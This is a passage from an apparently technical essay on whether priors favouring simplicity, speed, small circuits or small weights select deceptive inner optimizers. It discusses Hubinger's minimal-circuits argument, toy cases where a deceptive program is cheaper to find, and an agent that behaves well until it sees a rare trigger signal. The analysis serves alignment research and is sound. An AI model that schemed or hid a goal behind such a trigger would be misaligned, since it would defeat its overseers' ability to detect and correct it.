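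The deletion argument also fails for an agent that doesn't treat good performance as a means to something else. Wei Dai considered the smallest circuit that would do as well as humans at passing on their genes in some range of environments. Such a circuit would save computation by aiming directly at useful subgoals, such as eating tasty food and making friends, rather than working out each time how they help it reproduce. It would keep pursuing them in new environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed that this was important and said his arguments could plausibly apply only to downstream daemons, whose goals are things that good predictions help bring about. Pressure to use few gates could make agents like Wei Dai's more common, because skipping that reasoning saves gates.

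When a problem has several acceptable answers, an agent can also influence which one is chosen. Another commenter described a program that looks for a travelling salesman's route by trying every possibility. A daemon that wanted the salesman to visit a particular city first could put routes starting there at the front of the list. This would sometimes work, and reordering the list need not take any extra gates.

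### Agents that come with the task

Some problems need a solution that contains an agent. Suppose we play a series of games against an opponent and look for a small circuit that predicts its moves. Because the opponent is an agent, a circuit that predicts it well may have to contain one. The commenter who proposed this example anticipated the obvious objection that we got an agent because we asked for one, so he made the opponent more devious.

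In the revised version, the later games differ from the early ones used to select the circuit, and the opponent knows this. During the early games, the opponent imitates a different agent, which looks for strategies whose best reply is open to a strong counter-reply. The smallest circuit that predicts the early games contains the imitated agent. We win those games by playing the best reply to the circuit's predictions, then lose the later ones, when the opponent uses the counter-reply. The opponent had already put this agent into the data by imitating it, so selecting a small circuit did not create it.

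The circuit that simulates any program given as input is a simpler case of this, since the agent is part of the input. Christiano thought a workable version of his conjecture would have to exclude problems with agents built into them, perhaps by requiring the problem to be "generic" in some sense.

He later asked a narrower question, whether the search for small circuits can itself cause deceptive behaviour or is always an "innocent bystander" to some other cause. If the search is never the cause, a penalty on computation could still be useful, provided people can remove the other sources of deception. Forecasting a world full of people would remain a hard case, because any accurate predictor of such a world has to model agents.

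### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger proposed another source of deception in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). A small circuit might contain a learning algorithm, and that algorithm might produce a deceptive model while the circuit runs. For example, a task might be to classify a new image, given a set of labelled ones. Engineers solve such tasks by training a model on the labelled images and then running it on the new one. If there are enough different tasks of this kind, the smallest circuit that solves them all may have to do the same.

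The formal version uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of tasks with repeated decisions. Each task T has states, actions, a probability distribution over starting states, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy π chooses an action in every state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward in task T. Hubinger also assumes a test C(π, x), which is true if the policy behaves deceptively in state x. A policy counts as deceptive if C(π, x) is true for at least one x.

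The argument has two premises:

1. There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B first searches for a good policy and then runs it. Call this circuit π_learn.
2. The set includes a task, T_bad, on which π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy.

Hubinger then combines the tasks into one large task, T\*. Its states are the states of all the original tasks, kept separate so that each state belongs to exactly one of them. A run begins by picking an original task at random, with equal probability, and then picking one of its starting states. From there the actions, transitions and rewards are those of the original task, and the run never moves into another one. If there are n tasks, then for any policy π

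V_T\*(π) = (1/n) × Σ V_T(π), summed over the n original tasks

The expected reward in the large task is the average reward over the original tasks, so the same circuits reach B in both cases, and the smallest of them is π_learn. (If several circuits tie for smallest, the same ones tie in both cases.) By the second premise, π_learn behaves deceptively in some state of T_bad. That state is also a state of T\*, so the smallest circuit for T\* is deceptive.

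The derivation is valid, but the second premise can conflict with the reward threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each with a maximum reward of 1. A circuit that earns no reward on one task can average at most 0.999, so a threshold of 0.9995 would exclude it. A deceptive policy that performs well on T_bad and misbehaves only after training would still meet the threshold, but it would have to count as deceptive in a state of T_bad even though it does nothing bad there.

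### A fast search for a slow policy

The second premise needs explaining, because deceptive reasoning takes gates and the circuit is supposed to have as few as possible. Hubinger answers, as he did about speed priors, that the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. *training trace priors and speed priors* raises the same problem and predicts that the simple programs such a search finds will be deceptive.

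A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the circuit contains no ready-made policy and tries every string of L bits as a program, running each for t steps at one gate per step. This takes about 2^L × t gates. Let the shortest honest program that works have 30 bits and take 1,000 steps, and let a deceptive one have 28 bits and take 2,000:

- Finding the honest program takes 2^30 × 1,000 gates, or about 1.07 trillion.
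- Finding the deceptive program takes 2^28 × 2,000 gates, or about 0.54 trillion.

The deceptive program runs for twice as long as the honest one, but the circuit that finds it is half the size of the circuit that finds the honest one. For this kind of search, the logarithm of the gate count is L + log2 t, which is Levin's formula for Kt. A strict linear penalty on the outer circuit therefore becomes a lenient logarithmic penalty on the programs it finds. Although real learning algorithms don't try every string, and whether the deceptive program is shorter depends on the disputed sign of d, the example doesn't require anything exotic.

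Hubinger calls the difficulty "forwarding the guarantee". Selecting a circuit for having few gates doesn't make that circuit select for few gates in its own search. A solution would be a training process whose models use the same process whenever they train models of their own. Proving that such a process exists is hard because a small change in the outer penalty can abruptly change which kind of inner search incurs the lowest penalty.

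Christiano found the argument a reasonably convincing reason to answer no to his original question, but he also suggested a way around it. Suppose people have a search method that never produces deception and works about as well as the alternatives. They use it to find a model M, which runs its own unsafe search and bases its forecast on the result. The people judging M can't check the forecast directly, perhaps because it concerns the distant future, so they have to judge it by how M arrived at it. If they understand why the safe method is better, they will trust a forecast more when M used that method for its own search. Training would then push M towards using it. Christiano said it was totally unclear whether this could work recursively, but he thought it plausible enough that the counterexample shouldn't deter people from penalizing computation. The approach also requires the judges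 to see which kind of search M used, which may be difficult if the search is spread through a large network.

### A proof about any property at all

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. If "behaves deceptively" is replaced with "answers honestly", the same steps show that if a smallest circuit for a set of tasks answers honestly on at least one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit answers honestly somewhere. The proof doesn't use the assumption about search either. It only needs a set of tasks whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively on at least one of them.

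The commenter also pointed out that the converse is trivial, since a single task is a set with one member. Some set of tasks therefore has a deceptive smallest circuit if and only if some single task does. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it. He said that he discussed search to make the premises plausible, and that he would be much less confident of similar premises about other properties.

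The proof shows that if deception arises for a set of tasks, it also arises for a single task, so having only one task is not enough to prevent it. The proof assumes that deception arises for the set, and the evidence for that is the analogy with how engineers solve learning problems. The December 2022 review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cites Hubinger's post for "strong reasons to believe" that both speed and simplicity priors select such learners, given enough variety in the tasks and large enough models. The proof can't be one of those reasons, because it assumes this selection.

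The argument also doesn't establish what share of predictors are agentic. If both premises hold, at least one task has a deceptive smallest circuit, but the proof doesn't show whether such tasks are one in ten or one in 10^100. Calculating the share would also require the combined weight of all the circuits with low loss, and the proof concerns only the smallest. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computing time can't be the whole solution but might be part of one.

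### Whether learning is ever the smallest solution

The first premise is easier to attack. One critic asked why the smallest circuit would learn a good policy when it could have the policy wired in. People need machine learning because they can't write an image-recognition program directly, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anyone could find. If the smallest circuit leaves out deception because it is wasteful, it should also leave out wasteful search and keep only the result. With several tasks, the circuit could identify the current task and then apply the best policy for it.

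Hubinger replied that this works only while there are few tasks. Each new task makes a stored list of answers longer, whereas a learning algorithm needs about the same computation per task however many tasks there are. For example, he thought it would be hard to do better than something like gradient descent at finding the lowest points of a large enough set of convex (bowl-shaped) functions. The critic accepted that learning would beat a stored list but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat learning.

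Counting to 104,858 takes only 17 bits, so even short inputs can distinguish enough types of maze for search to need the smaller circuit. Images come in far more varieties. But the crossover assumes that every new type needs 10 gates of its own. If one rule covers many types, R grows more slowly and the crossover requires more types. With one new rule for every thousand types, it would require more than 104 million types.

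A circuit can't reuse the same gates in a loop, but it may still need fewer gates if it contains general problem-solvers. A commenter on Christiano's question described a task that breaks down into many instances of two problems, where the largest possible numbers of each never occur together. Suppose that an input can contain up to 10 instances of either problem but never more than 12 in all. A circuit with separate parts for each problem needs 20 parts, while one whose parts can solve either problem needs only 12. The second circuit is smaller as long as a general part is less than 1.67 times the size of a special one. For 100 problems under the same limits, a circuit needs 1,000 special parts or 12 general ones, and a general part could be 83 times as large as a special one.

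Hubinger also cited work by Ortega and colleagues, who had written that learning algorithms can arise "spontaneously" when a model of limited capacity trains on data from a single source. A reader doubted the connection, because the proof shows only that one source of data can be equivalent to a sequence of several, not that a trained model searches for anything. Hubinger agreed about the proof but thought the work's broader point still applied, since a learning algorithm is a kind of search.

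In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that the case for expecting internal search comes from description length, which ignores how much computation a program needs to run. By "search" he means evaluating several candidates and returning the best one. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but sorting 20 different items this way would take about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average.

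Training a network, by contrast, means finding the best use of a fixed computational budget. Vendrov imagines at most 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiply-adds each, or 5 billion in total, with 100 kilobytes of working memory. If evaluating one candidate took a million multiply-adds, evaluating 5,000 would use the whole budget, which a direct policy could instead use to work out a single good answer. Vendrov therefore expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

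He allows for exceptions where a task has few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. There may be no shortcut in such tasks, and search may need few or no extra resources. A preference for simplicity could then be enough to favour search. He also limits the claim to search, so gradient descent might still produce systems that steer towards a goal without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does. These systems wouldn't count as internal optimizers under the usual definition, but they could still pursue goals in the world.

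Vendrov called his argument mostly orthogonal to Hubinger's. Hubinger asks whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception in the worst case, while Vendrov is concerned with what usually happens. Both could be right, since Hubinger's first premise needs only one sufficiently varied set of tasks, even if search is inefficient on nearly everything else. Vendrov also pointed out that gradient descent doesn't minimise circuit size. It keeps the amount of computation fixed and, in his view, favours small weights, although a theorem links the size of the weights to circuit size. He thought an argument like Hubinger's could probably be made for small weights too.

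Fixing the amount of computation also weakens the case against daemons. The smallest circuit has no spare gates, but a network performs the same number of operations whether or not all of them are useful. Wasted computation counts against the network only if using that computation for something else would have lowered the loss.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses it for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it well. A method can fit this definition while evaluating very few candidates. Human problem-solvers, for example, spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov replied that people may directly consider only a few dozen possibilities, so he wouldn't call their reasoning very search-like. His budget argument is about the resources needed to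 evaluate many candidates, so it is much weaker against a general problem-solver that evaluates only a few.

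## Random network weights as a prior

A neural network of fixed size has a natural measure that involves neither Turing machines nor gate counts: draw all of its weights at random and record which function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study this measure through the map in their title. The parameter-function map takes a list of weights θ to the function f_θ that a network with those weights computes. Many lists of weights lead to the same function, so a random draw makes some functions more likely than others:

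P(f) = the probability that f_θ = f, when θ comes from a fixed distribution (usually a Gaussian)

To sample from the low-loss set L, draw weights repeatedly and throw back every network that gets a training example wrong. For a function f that fits all the data,

P(f | data) = P(f) / μ(L)

where μ(L) is the probability that a random network fits the data. The measure itself is on weights, so if some settings compute f by searching and others compute it from a table, both contribute to P(f).

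### Why simple functions get more weight

A single artificial neuron is small enough to calculate exactly. Give it two inputs, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and w1, w2 and b are independent draws from the same Gaussian centred on zero. There are 16 functions of two such inputs, and the geometry of the three-dimensional weight space gives their probabilities:

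| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore at least one input (always 1, copy x1, and so on) | 6 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and their variants with negated inputs | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depend on whether the inputs are equal | 2 | 0 |

Equal weight on functions would give each one 6.25%. The neuron always outputs 1 if b is larger than |w1| + |w2|, whatever the signs of w1 and w2. AND is less likely because it requires the right signs for w1, w2 and b.

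For larger networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a general bound from earlier work by Dingle, Camargo and Louis:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + c)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the complexity of f, and a and c depend on the network but not on f. A coding argument shows why some bound of this kind must hold. Anyone who knows the network's design can, in principle, list all the functions in order of probability, from most to least likely. A function with probability 2^−k is among the first 2^k on the list, so its position takes about k bits to write down. Likely functions therefore have short descriptions. The argument doesn't prove that some functions are much more likely than others, so the experiments were needed to test that.

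Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. It has 128 possible inputs, so each function is a truth table of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 tables, or about 3.4 × 10^38. They drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each table came up. All the common tables had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns in a string read from left to right. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. A function's probability was also related to the size of its smallest Boolean expression and to two measures of how easily changing the input changes the output.

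They then sampled weights for a convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, and recorded its labels for 1,000 photographs. This time they measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input with a different label. Labellings with a low ratio were again more probable.

In the small network, the frequencies fitted a simple law with nothing to adjust. The r-th most common function has probability

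P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

The most common function should come up in about 1.1% of draws. If the law also holds for functions too rare to observe, probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude.

The law also implies that a random network is not usually simple. Functions ranked between 2^k and 2^(k+1) have a combined probability of about 1/128 for every k, so half the total weight lies beyond rank 2^64. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of balance as a bias that exactly counteracts the exponential growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the function's table. Nobody can compute this length in general, so any measurement needs a substitute such as Lempel-Ziv complexity.

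They experimented with Boolean functions and varied the prior by moving networks between an ordered regime and a chaotic one, where small changes to an input can produce very different outputs. They combined each prior with an estimate of how well functions fit the data, based on their errors. This accurately predicted which functions networks computed after training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step.

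A rough calculation shows why a balanced prior can still generalize. Suppose that each level of complexity from 1 to 128 bits has a total weight of 1/128, and that the true function has a complexity of 30 bits. Its weight is then about 2^−37. After 64 training examples, a function unrelated to the true one has a 2^−64 chance of fitting them all, so the unrelated functions that fit have a combined weight of about 2^−64. The true function outweighs them by a factor of 2^27, or about 134 million. The overfitting objection to counting functions therefore doesn't apply to random weights.

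### Whether training resembles sampling

Nobody trains a network by drawing weights until one fits, because it would take far too long. A bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use gives an idea of how long. Let ε be the expected error on new data of a network drawn at random from those that fit m training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/μ(L)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

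The larger the fraction of random networks that fit the data, the lower the upper bound on the error. For a convolutional network and 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, the calculated bound was 13.4%, while trained networks had an error of 2.3%. Working backwards from 13.4% gives a μ(L) of roughly 10^−620. Tossing coins would label all the digits correctly with a probability of about 10^−3,010. These experiments therefore give usable estimates of μ(L), the denominator of the agentic share, but none of them estimates the numerator.

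In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training finds each function about as often as random sampling would. Their main experiment used 10,000 digits labelled odd or even and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They trained it a million times from different random weights, stopped each run once the network got every training example right, and recorded its labels for the same 100 test images. They counted networks that gave the same 100 labels as one function, so there were 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible functions.

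For comparison, they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a distribution that describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks. The effect of the training data on this distribution is easy to calculate, so they didn't have to keep sampling random networks until one fit the data.

The two methods agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% after training and 1.61% under sampling. The two methods' probabilities also correlated strongly for pictures of clothing and reasonably well for film reviews. For the reviews, a recurrent network trained on 45,000 reviews, and each function was a set of labels it could give to 50 others. The measure of complexity was the critical sample ratio, as in the photograph experiment. Functions with a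 low ratio tended to have higher probability and fewer errors.

The agreement is weaker for rare functions. In the main experiment, 913 functions came up under both methods. They covered 99.96% of the samples but only 97.70% of the training runs, so about one run in 43 ended at a function that sampling never produced. This hardly affects average accuracy, but it could greatly change how common agentic predictors are. They might make up one in a million sampled functions and one in a hundred trained ones, and the two distributions could still agree this well.

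Training may also erase some of what the random start contributed. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify photographs, varying the scale of the starting weights by a factor of 25. With plain SGD, small steps and batches of 128, networks at every scale reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread of 26.5 percentage points. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the spread was 4.3 points. A standard recipe with larger steps, momentum, altered copies of the images and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) reduced it to 0.0 and reached 94.2% accuracy.

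A network's weights after training can depend on its initial weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. If training moves the weights smoothly downhill on the error, a² − b² stays constant. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially, and large or noisy steps also change it. Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from such effects during training, rather than from the prior at initialization.

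Their results show only that a prior based on the exact starting distribution can't fully describe the trained network, since the same start leads to different results under different training methods. The networks used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Multiplying all the weights of a normalized layer by ten therefore leaves its function unchanged but makes each training step smaller relative to the weights. Part of the spread may come from training too slowly instead of from a different prior over functions. Even when training erases the effect of the starting scale, it may still favour functions that many weight settings compute.

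### Simple outputs and short programs

These measurements all describe the network's outputs. Lempel-Ziv complexity estimates how compressible a truth table is, and the critical sample ratio measures how often nearby inputs get different labels. The arguments about search and deception depend on the length of the program inside the network, which neither metric measures.

A short program guarantees a short description of its outputs. If a network computes its answers with a program of L bits, a table of those answers has Kolmogorov complexity of at most L plus a constant, because running the program on every input produces the table. But a compressor may not find this description. For example, it compresses the digits of pi no better than random digits, although a short program prints them.

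Search can have the same effect. The maze program S is only 400 bits long, but moving one wall in a maze can change the whole route, so a list of its routes may look complicated. A bias towards outputs that look simple could lower S's prior probability even though S is short. Simple outputs also don't imply a simple program. For example, an agent that has decided to answer "no" to every question has the same truth table as a network whose last layer is stuck at zero.

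The network in the Boolean experiments is also too small for search to save any bits. With seven binary inputs, the output table has 128 bits and takes little more than 128 bits to write out, so a 400-bit search program can't be the shortest way to produce it. Experiments of this size therefore can't show whether random weights favour search on larger problems.

The correlation with the smallest Boolean expression comes closer to what is needed, because the size of an expression measures a computation. But it measures the smallest computation of the function, and a network may compute the function another way. Every measure in these experiments gives S and D the same value, because they output the same routes.

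The results limit how common agents that predict badly can be. If sampled networks are wrong on 1.61% of test images on average, then at most 3.2% of them can be wrong on half of the images or more. The same reasoning gives no limit for agents that are wrong on only one input in a million.

### A goal that can be swapped

Belrose and Pope objected to the idea that a network keeps its goal in a separate slot. A bias towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes, suggests another objection. Replacing the contents of a goal slot would change the network's behaviour everywhere at once. Such an abrupt change looks like a high-frequency feature, so a network biased towards low frequencies should rarely have a goal slot.

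Frequency can be defined exactly for functions of bits using parities. The parity of a set of bits is whether an odd or even number of them are 1, and every function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. A parity's frequency is the number of bits in it, so the parity of all the bits has the highest frequency. The single neuron's bias is consistent with a preference for low frequencies, because the two functions it can never compute are the parity of its inputs and the opposite of that parity.

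Suppose one input bit, g, sets which of two opposite goals a network pursues, so that flipping g reverses every answer. If outputs and bits are written as +1 and −1, the network computes g × h(x), where h gives the answers when g is +1. Multiplying by g adds one bit to every parity in the sum for h, so the frequency rises by only one, even though g affects every answer. If j bits choose among 2^j different goals, the frequency rises by at most j. Making a network's goal swappable therefore does not by itself make its function high-frequency.

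The argument is even weaker if the goal is stored in the weights. Frequency describes how the output changes with the input, but the stored goal is the same for every input. Under random weights, the probability of getting a suitable goal depends on how many weight settings encode one. Almost any goal will do for a schemer, so schemers have the same advantage here as they do among padded programs.

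A bias against high frequencies also barely penalizes an agent that behaves well until it sees a rare signal. Suppose the agent reverses its answer only when 20 particular bits have the right values, which happens for about one input in a million. This raises its average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes that alter the output, by at most 2 × 20 / 2^20, or about 0.00004.

Parity tasks test how strong the bias toward low frequencies is when only a high-frequency function fits the data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks to find the parity of a hidden half of the input bits. With 16 input bits there are 12,870 possible halves, so specifying one takes about 14 bits of information. A circuit then needs only seven gates to compute the parity of the eight chosen bits. Parity therefore has a short program and a small circuit, but it is as sensitive to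 those eight bits as a function can be, because flipping any one of them always changes the answer.

A plain feedforward network and a transformer, the design behind large language models, both learned the 16-bit task perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible inputs. So the bias doesn't prevent networks from learning such functions, though it could still be strong. By the reasoning used for the 30-bit function, unrelated functions that fit all 8,000 examples by luck are left with a total weight of about 2^−8,000. If training resembled sampling, the prior could penalize parity by thousands of bits and parity would still outweigh those functions.

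The penalty shows up when easier features are available. In another experiment, Paren gave the networks five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one harder parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted almost all the training data, which they could do by using the easy features and memorizing the rest. They usually failed to learn the reliable parity once it involved ten or more input bits.

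Transformers also had trouble with optimization. On an 18-bit parity task with 80,000 examples, a transformer's training accuracy was still near chance, at 50.6%, after 10,000 steps, but it learned the task perfectly when Paren trained it for 100,000 steps. A prior over functions leaves out this kind of difficulty because sampling from it involves no training steps. An agent might likewise have substantial probability under the prior and still be hard to find by training.

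### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Another line of work connects random weights with the size of the computation. Ebtekar and colleagues draw on a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space. A wide network whose weights are redrawn at random until it fits the data is therefore likely to be equivalent to a narrow one, and small feedforward networks can directly encode small circuits.

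A toy example shows where the extra prior probability comes from. The network has 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output, and each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero. Each hidden unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the network has 1,100 weights, or 4,400 bits. The example function needs only five hidden units.

- The five useful units have 55 weights, which take 220 bits.
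- Each of the other 95 units has no effect if its outgoing weight is zero, which takes 4 bits per unit, or 380 bits in total.
- The 950 incoming weights of those 95 units can have any values.

A random draw therefore produces the function with probability at least 2^−600. A function that needs one exact setting of all 1,100 weights has probability 2^−4,400, or about 2^−3,875 after counting every ordering of the hidden units. The spare units' incoming weights can take any value, like the unused bits of a padded program, but having to switch off each spare unit still lowers the probability.

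For a network that computes its answer in a single pass, this mechanism resembles a prior on circuit size, because each repeated step of a search needs another set of units with their own weights. If each extra gate fixes even one bit of the weights, the rules R get far more prior probability than the search S when there are 200 types of maze. The agent D is then less probable than S by a factor of at least 2^262,144, unless its extra reasoning always reaches the same conclusion, which can then be built into the network.

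A network that runs repeatedly, however, can reuse its weights. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back uses the same weights at every step, so a loop of a million steps needs no more weights than a loop of ten. Ebtekar and colleagues note that recurrence and external memory turn circuits into universal machines, and that transformers with a chain of thought move in that direction. They leave open whether the bias towards narrow networks extends to short programs in general, and what it implies for practical training methods. If the bias does extend to short programs, search regains the advantage it had under description length.

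The evidence on random weights therefore counts against internal optimizers mainly in single-pass networks, on tasks where a modest set of rules is enough. It is much less informative about models that reason over many steps, and it doesn't show whether an internal optimizer's objective would concern the world. That depends on how many weight settings compute the answers as S does and how many as D does, and none of these experiments counted them.

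## Weight norm, circuit size and program length

Drawing weights at random does not account for weight decay, which most training procedures use to keep weights small. Two recent theorems relate the size of a network's weights to circuit size and to description length. Which theorem applies depends on whether the network can run the same weights repeatedly.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

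new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × slope of the loss

η is the step size, λ is the decay strength, and the slope is how fast the training loss rises as the weight increases. If ηλ is 0.0001, a weight that doesn't affect the loss halves about every 7,000 steps. A weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero.

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding (λ/2) × Σw² to the loss, where Σw² is the square of the network's L2 norm. The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero, the negative log of their prior probability is a multiple of Σw² plus a constant, so the weights with the lowest penalized loss are the most probable given the data. Engineers now usually train large networks with a variant that applies the decay separately from the gradient step, for which this interpretation does not hold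 exactly.

Other parts of training also favour small weights, including noise in the training steps, early stopping and the choice of starting weights (Musat, 2026, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*). In some small artificial tasks, a network memorizes its training data and begins to generalize only much later, without seeing any new examples. Researchers call this grokking, and weight decay alone can cause it. One explanation is that once the training error is close to zero, weight decay moves the network through the low-loss set towards the settings with the smallest norm.

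### Circuit size in networks without loops

A residual network (ResNet) keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds a correction to it instead of replacing it. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) compares a cost on the weights of such a network with the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute the same function. The networks can have any depth and width, but the signal passes through each layer only once.

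A network outputs real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes f with an error of at most ε. Jacot's theorem concerns how fast this number grows as the permitted error shrinks:

C(f, ε) ≤ c × ε^(−γ)

With γ = 3, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many gates. Jacot focuses on functions with γ above 2, for which the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities, however many functions there are. This makes the problem of finding a small circuit approximately convex, which might make it easier to solve by gradual improvement. He estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, based on published measurements of how their error falls with more data.

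The cost on the weights isn't the L2 norm. Its simplest version is

R(θ) = Σ |θ_i| × (how strongly the output depends on θ_i)

so a weight that has no effect on the output costs nothing, however large it is. The proofs use a more complicated version, which is also a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values.

Jacot turns a network into a circuit by pruning it. Suppose we delete connections at random, keeping the important ones more often, and scale up those that remain so that the output stays right on average. Roughly R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error below ε. If R is 10 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 connections, whether the original network had a million or a billion. A circuit can then do the arithmetic for the remaining connections.

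In the other direction, Jacot turns a circuit into a network by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A few artificial neurons can compute each of these. Additional layers convert real inputs to binary and interpolate between the results.

Put together, the two constructions give an upper and a lower bound. For any ω above 1 and any small positive δ, up to constant factors:

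1. If networks with R of about ε^(−(ω − 1)) can approximate f to within ε, then circuits with about ε^(−(2ω + δ)) gates can too.
2. If circuits of size about ε^(−(ω − δ)) can approximate f to within ε, then networks with R of about ε^(−(ω − 1)) can too.

The exponent in the first statement is about twice the exponent in the second. With ω = 3 and an error of 0.1, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a network with an R of about 100, and pruning that network is only guaranteed to give a circuit of at most about 1,000,000 gates. So minimizing R is guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is at most roughly the square of the smallest circuit's size.

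That gap is wide enough to matter for the maze programs. Suppose the smallest circuit were the rules R, with 2,000 gates for 200 types of maze. The square of that size is 4 million, which is more than the search S, at about 1.05 million gates, or the agent D, at about 1.31 million. The theorem is about growth rates and its constants are unspecified, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single size. But a guarantee this loose wouldn't exclude either S or D.

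Jacot suspects that the full gap arises only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. For functions built from smooth parts, an earlier result of his gives exponents much closer to the best possible.

The two bounds also differ in other ways. The first measures a circuit's error on average and the second measures it in the worst case. The second also counts gates in a way that favours parallel circuits. If the layers of a circuit have n₁, n₂, … gates, its size in this bound is

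(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + …)^(3/2)

A million gates count as a million if they sit side by side in one layer, but as a billion if they form a chain. The higher count for chains would heavily penalize a step-by-step search, though Jacot thinks it is probably an artefact of the proof.

Both bounds also depend on the function's smoothness. Its output must not change too abruptly when the input changes slightly. A circuit can easily compute a jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold, but such a jump violates this condition. R therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

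The theorem doesn't show that ordinary weight decay minimizes circuit size. Jacot chose a different penalty partly because the L2 norm behaves badly in deep networks. In deep fully connected networks, it roughly corresponds to a kind of rank, which describes how many dimensions a function uses. But he argues that small circuits generalize nearly as well as short programs on many tasks. The exceptions are tasks where the program's running time is much larger than its length, as it is for S.

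### Program length in looped networks

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, with each pass starting from the previous pass's output. Musat studies one whose weights have constant precision, meaning that every weight is a multiple of some fixed δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. The network's working memory grows by one position with each pass, and the network determines when to output a symbol and when to stop. It can compute anything a Turing machine can.

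Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, which is f's Kolmogorov complexity. Then Musat proves that

(smallest Σ|θ_i|^p) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where the minimum is over all looped transformers that compute f. Here p can be any number from 1 up, and p = 2 gives the squared L2 norm of weight decay. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

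The logarithm comes from the positions of the non-zero weights. The value of a constant-precision weight can store only a few bits, but the weight's position in a large matrix can store many more.

#### From weights to a program

Every non-zero weight has a size of at least δ, so a network for which the left-hand side equals k has at most k non-zero weights. Removing every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero leaves matrices with at most about k rows and k columns. A program can then describe the network by listing its non-zero weights.

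Giving a row and a column for each weight would take 2 × log2 k bits per weight. But it takes only a multiple of k bits to record how many non-zero weights each row contains, and then each weight needs only its column. The values take another multiple of k bits, and the code that runs the network has a fixed length. The total is

k × log2 k + (a constant) × k

so K(f) can't be larger than this. Solving for k gives a lower bound on the norm of about K(f) / log2 K(f).

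#### From a program to weights

The other reduction stores an n-bit program in a square matrix whose entries are all either 0 or δ. If the matrix has b rows and k non-zero entries, there are "b² choose k" ways to place those entries, so their positions can encode about log2(b² choose k) bits. With a suitable b, storing the program takes about n / log2 n non-zero entries.

The network reads the matrix one entry at a time, using one pointer for the current column and another for the current row. For each row, it takes the entry in the current column, adds δ if the row is the current one, then subtracts δ and replaces any negative result with zero. Only the current row can give a positive result, and that result is exactly the stored entry. The pointers then move to the next entry. The number of weights needed for this is proportional to b and becomes negligible compared with k as n grows.

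As the network reads, it copies the entries into its working memory. Another part then simulates, one step per pass, a fixed Turing machine that decodes and runs the program. That part needs the same number of weights for every program.

As under the universal prior, running time costs nothing, because a slow program only makes the network go round the loop more often.

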